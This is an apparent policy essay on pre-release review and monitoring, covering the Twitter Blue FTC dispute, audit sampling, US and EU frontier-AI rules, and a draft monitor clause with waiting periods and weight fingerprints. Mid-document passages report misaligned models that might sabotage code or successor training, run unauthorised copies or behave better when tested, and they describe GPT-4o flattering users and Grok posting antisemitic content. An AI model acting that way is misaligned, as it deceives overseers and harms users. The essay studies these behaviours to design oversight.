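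Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The FRONTIER Act would also close other federal routes for blocking a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but would replace them with an order that takes effect immediately. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators without licensing standards would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic said it would rewrite its draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained sensible policies.

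There is a reasonable case for going to a judge first. An official could use an emergency power to punish a company that had criticized the government, and six weeks off the market could be very expensive. Judges can also act within days when they have to. But government lawyers would first need evidence about a model that its developer understands much better than they do, and the public would bear the risk while they gathered it.

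Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause in AI development but proposes five principles for legislation. Under these principles, the government could block releases, internal use and even training that present an "unacceptable risk to the public", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

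| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger required | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides first | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | The government, through an administrative process |
| Who tests or reviews models | Licensed private reviewers | Registered private evaluators | Government agencies, licensed private testers or both |

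On paper, the November proposal is the strongest of the three because it does not require the danger to be imminent or the government to go to court first. But it is an outline, and the word "unacceptable" leaves almost everything for the rule writers to decide.

None of these powers is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, one of its sponsors wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Amodei's latest proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told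 Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Whether advice is enough

The case for letting the reviewer stop a release is that a firm can ignore advice when it matters most. A team that has spent a year on a product and sees a competitor about to launch will find reasons to disagree with the reviewer. Amodei makes a related point about the whole industry, that even one company defecting puts the public at risk when all the others behave safely.

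A deadline can weaken a review in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which a federal center must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if the center doesn't finish in time. If the center had too few staff to meet the deadline, models could be released without a finished evaluation.

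Advice has some force because a firm that launches against a written warning will have to explain that warning to a judge if something goes wrong. This probably works well for harms that a firm can repair or pay for, such as those from privacy settings, but it works badly if the harm could be irreversible or larger than the firm could compensate.

One objection to a stop power is that it can turn a private company into a regulator. The FTC's proposal would let a firm hired by Meta decide when Meta could launch products again, without a public hearing. The assessor would be unelected, and the public could not easily question its decisions. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because the private reviewer reports a danger and a public official decides what to do. This works only if the official has enough staff to judge the warning, and a critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The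 FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

Opponents also worry that reviewers will be too cautious because they don't bear the losses from delays. A reviewer may lose its reputation for clearing a dangerous product but seldom faces consequences for blocking a harmless one. The FRONTIER Act could strengthen this tendency, because a private reviewer could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. The bill has no comparable penalty for false alarms, though it does protect reviewers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct.

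Even a good reviewer will raise many false alarms if dangerous releases are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 releases are dangerous. The reviewer catches 18 of them and wrongly objects to 98 of the 980 harmless ones (10%), so about 84% of its objections (98 of 116) are mistakes. If every objection blocks the release, 98 harmless products stay off the market until their makers win an appeal. If each objection instead leads to a 30-day hold and a closer look that corrects nine in ten false alarms, 88 harmless products are delayed a month and 10 stay blocked.

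This is a strong argument against letting the first reviewer refuse a release, but not against letting it impose a short hold. The reviewer should have to give written reasons for its objections and publish each year how many of them the agency or court upheld. A reviewer whose objections were mostly rejected would then at least have to explain why.

When a single firm is under a consent order or court judgment, the monitor could have the power to hold a release for up to 20 working days. To hold it longer, the monitor would have to persuade the agency or judge responsible for the order, who already knows the firm. Under an industry-wide law, a private reviewer's warning should trigger only the ten-day wait, and a public official should order any longer delay and defend it in court. If the official does nothing by the tenth day, the developer may launch, though the official's silence would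 again not count as approval.

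## Detecting skipped, rushed and divided reviews

A firm can have a good written review procedure and ignore it when a launch is urgent, so outsiders need records of what really happened. Twitter (now X) launched a paid service in November 2022 while under an FTC consent order, and several of its former security and privacy staff later testified about the launch.

### What Twitter had to do before a launch

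The FTC issued the order on 26 May 2022. The government had alleged that Twitter violated a 2011 order by collecting phone numbers and email addresses for account security and also using them to target advertising. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty.

Twitter's order, like Facebook's, requires the company to assess the risks of every change involving personal information before launch. It is stricter than Facebook's about changes the company considers harmless, because Twitter must explain in writing why each one poses no material risk. A team that wants to avoid the longer review therefore has to record a reason, which an assessor can later check.

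A change that poses a material risk needs a written report with fourteen items, much like Facebook's fuller report. The order also treats any new way of giving people access to user data as a change that needs review, even if the product stays the same.

The assessment has to come before the launch, but none of the fourteen items is a date. The report doesn't have to show when the review started or ended, or which version the reviewers saw, so a report written the week after a launch could look just like one written the week before.

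The clauses on evidence and record-keeping help an investigator more. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's word and must list the documents, samples and interviews behind each finding. The company must also keep for five years any record that calls its compliance into question. An engineer's email complaining about a skipped review would count, so deleting it would be a separate breach.

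### The launch of Twitter Blue

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and quickly pushed for a new version of Twitter Blue, its subscription service. Subscribers would get the blue check mark, which Twitter had previously given to notable accounts it had verified. The main public account of the launch is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), which draws on former employees' testimony. The filing doesn't give the launch date, but press reports at the time put it on 9 November.

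| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | The FTC issues the order |
| 27 October | Musk takes over |
| 4 November | Layoffs remove about half of the staff |
| About 9 November | The new Twitter Blue launches; the heads of information security and compliance resign |
| 10 November | The chief privacy officer resigns; the FTC writes to the company |
| 22 November | Deadline for the privacy and security program that the order requires |

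Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, testified that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's own software development process because the product and engineering team was working so fast. Lea Kissner, the head of information security, recalled Musk insisting that the service had to launch "right now", although the teams were so small they were struggling to keep Twitter running. Kissner also testified that cuts had effectively dismantled some of the protections around launch reviews.

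The security team did look at the product. Andrew Sayler, the director of security engineering, said that the team recommended ways to stop people from buying a check mark to impersonate someone else, and that some of these recommendations were not followed. Twitter suspended the service the day after the launch, following reports of fake accounts. One account, posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, had announced that insulin was free.

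So Twitter seems to have rushed the review and ignored some of its results, rather than skipped it. The filing doesn't list the steps staff left out or give the review's length. It is also one side's account, based on former employees, and no court has tested it. The government was cautious, writing that Musk had at times directed employees in a way that "may have jeopardized data privacy and security", as Axios' *DOJ* (2023) reported.

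The launch may not have broken the order. Twitter had 180 days to set up the program that included the launch reviews, and the new service came out about two weeks before that deadline. Impersonation also fits awkwardly into an order about users' personal information, since a fake Eli Lilly account can mislead the public without exposing anyone's data. A drafter could avoid the timing problem by requiring a simple review of major launches from the day the order takes effect and giving the firm six months to build the rest of the program.

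### The dispute over the FTC's questions

The order did not require Twitter to notify anyone before a launch, so the FTC had to investigate afterwards. It could demand documents and sworn answers within 14 days, and it took testimony from five former employees.

The company called this harassment, and in July 2023 it asked a federal court to end the order and spare Musk from testifying, arguing that the investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias". By then the FTC had sent the company 16 demand letters since the takeover, according to Fortune (2023). A March 2023 staff report by the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee had similarly accused the agency of overreaching to harass Musk's company.

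The critics' best example is probably a December 2022 letter from the FTC. Musk had invited journalists to examine internal Twitter documents, and the FTC asked the company to name every journalist given access and explain the purpose, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). Because the order concerned user data, it was fair to ask how the journalists got access and to which systems. Sayler and another former employee testified that Musk had reportedly wanted one journalist to have access to everything, and that security staff stepped in to limit it. The journalists' names and purposes had less to do with privacy, and a government agency should be careful about demanding them.

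The company also accused the FTC of pressuring its assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young. David Roque, a partner there, testified that he felt the agency was trying to influence the outcome before the work had started. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that FTC staff had only said they would be surprised by a report without negative findings, given what they already knew. Ernst & Young resigned in February 2023 over staff turnover and a lack of support from Twitter, where its main contact had changed six times in two months. An order could prevent such disputes by requiring the agency to communicate with the assessor in writing and send the company a copy.

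In November 2023, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied the company's requests. He held that the court "lacks the power" to release the company from an order the FTC had issued, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The ruling left the company's duties in place but didn't settle whether the Twitter Blue review was adequate.

In its pending petition to the FTC, X says it has never violated the order and has spent close to $17 million to comply. It also says a new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance. But the two-year assessment it describes began in May 2023, six months after the launch of Twitter Blue.

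X also argues that the launch reviews duplicate European privacy law. They overlap only partly, because European law requires a formal assessment beforehand only where the use of data is likely to create a high risk, while the FTC order covers every change. Public comments closed on 2 July, and the next step is a vote by the commissioners, according to the FTC (2026). Privacy groups oppose the petition, and a coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supports it (MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026)). No decision is known as of early December.

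### Five failures and the records that reveal them

Much of this dispute was about how many questions the FTC asked. With dated logs of every release and every review, its staff could have checked the Twitter Blue launch with a few documents and asked broader questions only if those documents looked wrong.

| Failure | What to compare | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
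| Skipped review | Release log and review log | No approval dated before the release | Staff filed the review under another name |
| Rushed review | Times of submission and approval | Much faster than similar reviews | Reviewers had worked with the team for weeks |
| Divided change | All updates over about three months | Small updates that add up to a large one | Engineers usually release software in small parts |
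| Late notice | Notice and internal launch plans | The firm had fixed the launch date long before | The date was only provisional |
| Paper review | Proposals before and after review | Reviewers never change or refuse anything | Teams have learned what reviewers accept |

### Matching releases with reviews

Software can check for skipped reviews. For each entry in the release log, it looks for an approval of the same version with an earlier date. If the approval is dated after the release, the review counts as skipped, however thorough it was.

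The software should match releases to approvals by version number, not by product name. Twitter had sold a subscription called Twitter Blue since 2021, so a search by name could have paired the November 2022 release with an approval of the older service.

Some changes never appear in a release log because they involve no new software, such as giving a journalist access to internal systems. In December 2022, Musk also had servers moved to another data center, and a former security director testified that staff didn't have time to wipe them first, as company policy required. To find changes like these, an assessor has to compare the review log with records of who can access each system and where equipment is located.

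### What a sample of 60 can find

Software can match all the entries, but a person has to read a review to see whether it covers what the firm released. That takes time, so an assessor will usually check only a sample.

Suppose a firm made 400 releases in a year and 5% of them, or 20, skipped review. The assessor picks 60 releases at random. Each has a 95% chance of having had a review, so the chance that all 60 did is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

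0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The chance of finding at least one skipped review is therefore 1 − 0.046 = 0.954, or about 95%. The exact figure is slightly higher, about 96%, because the assessor never picks the same release twice.

As with sorting errors, rare failures are much harder to find with a sample.

| Releases that skipped review, out of 400 | Chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one |
|---|---|
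| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 20 | 96% |

If a firm skipped only four reviews, the assessor would need to check about 210 releases, more than half of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A firm that skips review only for its most important launch of the year would probably go undetected. The assessor should therefore check all the biggest launches and sample the rest.

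Sampling is also better for finding a problem than for estimating how common it is. If the assessor finds three skipped reviews among the 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

All of this assumes that the release log is complete. If the firm leaves the 20 unreviewed releases out of the log, the assessor sees 380 releases, all with reviews, and has no chance of finding a skipped review even by checking every entry. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a team too rushed to request a review may also be too rushed to log the release.

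The assessor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with product changes found elsewhere. App stores publish update histories, help pages describe new features, and users complain when something changes. If the assessor collects 50 changes this way and finds only 45 of them in the log, the log is perhaps 90% complete, and the 400 releases it lists would imply a total of about 444. The true number is probably higher, since firms are most likely to log the changes that outsiders notice. For changes that users can't see, the assessor needs records from the system that installs new software on the firm's servers, because engineers can't easily bypass that system.

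### Reviews that are too fast

A rushed review usually leaves an approval in the log, so matching won't reveal it. The assessor has to compare how long the review took with how long similar ones took. If full reviews at a firm normally take four to nine working days and the one for its biggest launch took six hours, someone should explain why. Approvals that cluster in the last day before a launch also deserve a closer look.

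A team can easily distort these times. If it submits an empty form in March and fills it in the night before a launch in May, the review appears to have lasted two months. The log should therefore record both when the team first submitted the proposal and when the reviewers received the last important document.

Staff numbers are harder to fake. Suppose 12 reviewers each spend 120 hours a month on reviews and together complete 48 a month, an average of 30 hours per review. If half the reviewers leave and the number of reviews stays the same, the average falls to 15 hours. Nearly half of Twitter's security, governance, risk and compliance team left after the takeover. Kieran testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy program's controls, and Kissner put the figure at about half for information security. Twitter's order requires the company to keep the names, job titles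 and dates of service of people who work on compliance, so an assessor could have spotted this problem before looking at any products.

### Small updates that add up

A firm can avoid a review threshold by dividing a change into parts that each stay below it. For example, if a rule required a full review of any update that newly affects more than a million users, a firm could split a larger update into parts that each newly affect fewer.

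| Date | Update | Users newly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Friends can see which city a user is in | 600,000 |
| 9 February | The feature reaches two more countries | 300,000 |
| 23 March | The feature shows the neighborhood, and more users get it by default | 800,000 |

No single update needs a full review, but by the end of March 1.7 million people are sharing their neighborhood. The assessor can detect this by comparing the product on the first and last days of the quarter and asking whether the combined changes would have needed a review if the firm had released them all at once. Google's cookie commitments addressed a related problem by treating very frequent clearing of cookies as removal.

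Calendar quarters create a new way to avoid the rule, because the firm could hold the last update until 1 April. A rolling 90-day period would still cover that update.

Releasing software in small parts makes mistakes easier to find and undo, so the assessor shouldn't assume that a firm divided a change to evade review. If one planning document describes all three updates, the firm knew the full change from the start and should have requested a review before the first update. If the team thought of each update only after seeing how people used the last one, the review should come before the update that takes the total over the threshold.

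### Notices and launch plans

A firm that must give 30 days' notice can still mislead the reviewer about the date. It might announce a launch for 1 July and switch the feature on for some users in mid-June. It might also claim that a release is an emergency when it had booked the advertising six weeks earlier. The assessor can check both claims against internal schedules, app store submissions and advertising contracts. Records that another company also holds are especially useful because the firm can't quietly change them.

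If the firm must give notice soon after it decides to launch, the same records show when it decided. A date in an early plan may be only a guess, but one the firm has given its advertisers or investors usually isn't.

A firm where one person makes the decisions may have no plan for anyone to check. A former Twitter security director testified that he had seen a text message in which Musk ordered that an assistant be given immediate access to certain systems and threatened to fire anyone who stood in the way. A duty to keep launch records should therefore cover text messages, and someone should write down instructions given in meetings.

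### Reviews that never change anything

Reviewers can approve every release on time, with a complete file for each, and still have no influence, so the assessor should look for proposals that changed because of a review. If reviewers used to attach conditions to one proposal in ten, and neither the proposals nor the reviewers have changed, the chance of 60 unconditional approvals in a row is about 0.2% (0.9^60).

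The proposals may have improved because teams learned what reviewers reject and stopped proposing it. The assessor can check this by reading early drafts and asking whether teams dropped ideas after talking to a reviewer. With the chief executive's permission, a monitor could also have a team submit a few test proposals with obvious flaws, such as a feature that publishes users' home addresses. If the reviewers approve one of these, their other approvals are little evidence of careful review.

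Refusals and conditions matter only if the firm follows them. Twitter's security team gave sensible advice about impersonation, and counting its recommendations would have made the review look effective. The assessor needs to compare each recommendation with the product that users received.

These checks suit a single firm under an order, where the assessor can read internal messages and interview the people involved. Some of the most revealing evidence about Twitter came from former employees' sworn testimony, which is too slow and expensive to collect at every company in an industry. An industry-wide regulator could instead require each firm to file its release and review logs in a standard format every quarter, use software to compare them, and send investigators only where the dates conflict or an employee reports that the logs are wrong.

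## Placing the triggers in the life of a frontier AI model

Matching releases with reviews is fairly easy for a product like Twitter Blue, which was either on sale or not. It is harder for a frontier model, which has no single launch. Staff may use the model for months before the public does, selected customers may get access in between, and the developer keeps changing it after public release. A drafter has to decide which of these events should trigger a duty to notify or wait.

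An early trigger lets a reviewer prevent more harm but gives the reviewer less to test. At public release the reviewer can test the finished product, but by then some of the harm may already have happened.

### Training and checkpoints

During training, a reviewer can still prevent almost everything that could go wrong later, including theft. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that just storing a powerful model's weights can be an unacceptable risk because someone might steal them. Accidents can also happen this early. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, another testing organization, argues that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, and that tests of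 that checkpoint could not have caught it.

A reviewer can test an unfinished checkpoint for raw ability, such as whether it can find security flaws in software, but can't yet test most safeguards. Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters after that. The results therefore show what someone who stole the model could do with it, but not what customers will be able to do once the safeguards are in place.

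Nobody can review every checkpoint, so a trigger at this stage has to be selective. One option is to base it on the amount of computing used in training, which the developer knows in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 computing operations in training. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. The other option is to run a short set of capability tests at regular intervals during training and require notice when a checkpoint passes a threshold score.

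### First internal deployment

Once staff start using a model for real work, it can do damage inside the company. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) might plant flaws in the code it writes. Apollo Research also warns that such a model might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor.

A reviewer can now test something close to the finished model. The reviewer can also examine the company's controls, including whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, which systems the model can reach, and who responds to an alarm at night. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on these controls as on the model. The controls may also be easier to test than the model, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

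The drafter has to define "first" carefully. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* reproduces a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. That date would be too late for a trigger, since a research team of 50 could have been working with the model for weeks. A safer trigger is the first time anyone uses the model for something other than testing.

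A standstill can't cover testing, because the reviewer needs the test results. But a monitor could inspect the test environment, where the July attack began, before the developer runs any model above a certain capability there. The monitor could inspect it again whenever the developer connects the environment to something new.

### Partners, the public and the weights

Developers often give a new model to selected partners first, such as security companies that use it to find flaws in their own systems. At this point a reviewer can still prevent widespread misuse, and the developer can cut off a few partners within minutes. Partners' real work also reveals problems that test questions miss. The main danger is that access spreads. If forty partners each have 250 users, 10,000 people have access, and any of them could have a password stolen.

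At general release, the reviewer can test what users will get, including the filters and account checks. The developer can still withdraw the model, but it can't undo a cyberattack someone has already carried out with the model's help.

A trigger only at this stage can backfire, because while public release is delayed, the developer's staff may be using a much stronger model than anyone outside can examine. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public without also delaying development and internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then voluntarily withheld from the public for four months.

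A developer can't recall a model's weights once anyone can download them, and people can remove the safeguards by training the model further on their own computers. A reviewer therefore needs to test what the model can do after a skilled person has tried to strip its safeguards, even if the version on the developer's servers has tested well. The release of weights should be a separate trigger, even if the public has used the same model for a year. The case for a standstill is also strongest here, because the reviewer has no later chance to prevent harm.

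### Small updates with large effects

Two episodes from 2025 show why triggers should also cover changes after release.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI, it had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have led the model to flatter users. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

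An outside reviewer who saw only the same test results might have made the same mistake, but one who also saw the testers' comments would have had a reason to ask for a few more days. Such reviews would have been infrequent, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The change to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was smaller still. For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update to code separate from the underlying model. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts.

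Any trigger that depends on new weights would have failed to flag this change. So would a trigger that depends on the developer deciding to make a change, if xAI is right that the old instructions came back by accident. To catch such a change, someone has to compare the instructions the model is running on with the ones the reviewer saw.

### What the June 2026 order asks for

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closest to a federal release trigger in the United States. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can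 then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

The trigger is therefore the planned release to partners, which usually comes before public release. This is sensible because the government can help decide who gets the model first. But the 30 days are a maximum, and the order itself sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days could say it had taken part. The order also expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or preclearance requirement. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

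The agencies finished the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

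Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it, but it also makes planning difficult. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. It also expects that companies could come to feel they have to accept the voluntary window, especially if their competitors take part.

### What the states and the EU require

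California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The public may therefore not see the report until the model is released. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

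SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that got early access to protect its own systems would probably count as a user, so the report would be due before the public launch. If the bank got the model mainly to evaluate it, no report would be due yet. A developer could be tempted to call its whole early-access program an evaluation, because partners nearly always send back comments.

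The rules for updates are also generous to developers. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it sets its own trigger, which it must then follow. A change to system instructions, like the one at xAI, arguably doesn't modify the model. The risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of control, so developers wouldn't have to include flattery or hate speech in them.

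SB 53 does cover internal use, but only through scheduled reports. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If a developer starts using a new model the day after it sends a summary, the state might not hear about the risks for another three months.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rule on release reports as California's law, but it is stricter in a few other places. The state must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

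New York also has a permit-like rule that bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models, and developers normally renew it every two years. A company that has met both conditions can release a new model immediately.

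SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies the Illinois measure as S.B. 315 and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy while letting companies design their own safety practices. This helps explain why its release report has no waiting period.

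The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must complete a safety report before they put a model with systemic risk on the European market, and give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model is released there. They don't have to wait for a reply, but they must finish their own risk assessment before release. According to a passage of the code quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

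The code has the best rule for later changes. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the reasons it gave for considering the model safe, it must update the assessment and the report before the change reaches the market. This covers a new tool or a weaker filter as well as new weights. The developer still makes the first judgment, but an outsider can compare the change with the developer's report.

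| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days beforehand | Federal government | No, participation is voluntary |
| California and New York, release report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at the same time | The public | No |
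| California and New York, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services; an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York, disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating any frontier model in the state | Beforehand, with renewal every two years or after certain changes | The same New York office | Only until it has filed and paid |
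| EU code | Putting a model with systemic risk on the market | By the time of release | AI Office | Only until its own assessment is complete |

None of these rules guarantees a public reviewer time with a finished model before release. The June order comes closest, but it applies only to developers that choose to take part.

### Filing a fingerprint and waiting

Several recent proposals would make developers wait before using a new model internally. Amodei's November principles include "speed limits" to keep AI from improving itself too quickly. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he has in mind a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait.

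In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) describes how such a wait could start. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file to identify it. The same weights always give the same hash, and changing even one number in them gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the developer can file it without revealing the model.

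The developer then tests the checkpoint for a fixed number of calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. During that time, the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might need to grow because some problems, such as those involving large groups of AI agents or long tasks, take longer to appear.

The rule would apply to a whole family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. If a developer said that a model was not covered and later found that it was, the developer would pay a penalty.

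Anna Wang would let the developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If training had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait therefore makes staff use slightly older models without stopping their work. If the wait is 10 days and the developer files a new checkpoint every five days, then after the first 10 days the newest checkpoint staff can use is always between 10 and 15 days old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes this kind of lag from a freeze, under which no model above a certain capability can be used for AI research, however old it is.

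Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can currently confirm that the model an inspector tested is the one the company is using. The fingerprint solves this problem. With a filed hash, a dispute over which version the tests covered or when the wait began should take minutes to settle.

But the hash proves only that certain weights existed on a certain date. It doesn't show that anyone tested them well, and the auditor can't run tests on a hash. The auditor also needs access to the company's servers to check which weights are running there. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash, so they would have to file the compressed version too. A hash of the weights also wouldn't have helped with Grok, where the weights stayed the same.

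The exemption for safety testing is another weak point. It would probably have covered the models in the July attack. A company could also describe useful work as testing, for example by asking the model to improve the software that tests it. The auditor would need logs of what the model did during the wait.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes an added condition that a developer must have released a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. This would remove the incentive to keep the best model for internal research, and millions of users would find problems that the developer had missed. But it would also push companies to release a model early even when they had a good reason to hold it back, such as its ability to break into computers. For a model like that, it seems better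 to give access to a monitor and a few outside testers than to everyone.

### A model clause for a monitor

Anna Wang's proposal is written for a legislature. A monitor at one company can ask for more, because the monitor already has access to the company's systems and can check the fingerprints and discuss unclear cases. The clause below is for a developer under a consent order or court judgment. Its numbers are suggestions, and the tests belong in a separate schedule because they go out of date quickly.

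1. **Events.** The Developer must give the Monitor complete notice before it (a) first uses a covered model internally for anything beyond testing, (b) first gives partners or the public access to it, (c) releases its weights, or (d) makes a change described in paragraph 3 or 4 to a covered model already in use.
2. **Capability threshold.** A model is covered if any of its checkpoints scores above the level in the Schedule on any listed test. The Developer must run these tests every two weeks during training. It must treat an untested checkpoint as covered.
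3. **Named changes.** Notice is due for further training of the weights; new system instructions on refusals, tone or sources; a new tool that lets the model run code, spend money or control outside systems; and the removal or weakening of a safeguard.
4. **Cumulative change.** Notice is also due before any update that would move the model more than 3 percentage points from the last reviewed version on any listed test.
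5. **Fingerprints.** With each notice, the Developer must file fingerprints of the weights, the system instructions, the tool settings, the safeguards and the code that combines them. Software that the Monitor has approved must compare these with the running system every hour and report any difference to both sides.
6. **Waiting.** The Developer must wait 10 days after notice under 1(a), 30 days under 1(b) or 1(c), and 5 working days under 1(d). The Monitor may shorten the wait, or extend it once by up to 20 working days with written reasons.
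7. **Emergencies.** To contain an immediate danger, the Developer may make the smallest change that works or return to the last reviewed version. It must tell the Monitor within 24 hours. It may use an unreviewed covered model only if the Monitor approves one named checkpoint for one incident.

The last sentence of paragraph 7 comes from Anna Wang's proposal, in which the auditor can release a single checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Without that limit, a developer could cite an attack by one AI model to justify deploying a much stronger one. The general rules for emergencies and for stopping the clock would still apply.

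Paragraph 4 matters most when a developer makes many small updates. Suppose one of the listed tests has 1,000 dangerous requests, and the last reviewed version answers 2.0% of them.

| Update | Dangerous requests answered | Change from the previous version | Change from the last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.2% | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |
| March | 4.1% | +0.9 points | +2.1 points |
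| April | 5.4% | +1.3 points | +3.4 points |

No single update looks serious, but the April version would answer nearly three times as many dangerous requests as the version the monitor reviewed. Comparing each version only with the previous one would never trigger a notice, but paragraph 4 requires one before the April update. Paragraph 4 is also less likely to raise a false alarm, because with 1,000 questions, chance could plausibly explain a rise of 1.2 points but is unlikely to explain a rise of 3.4.

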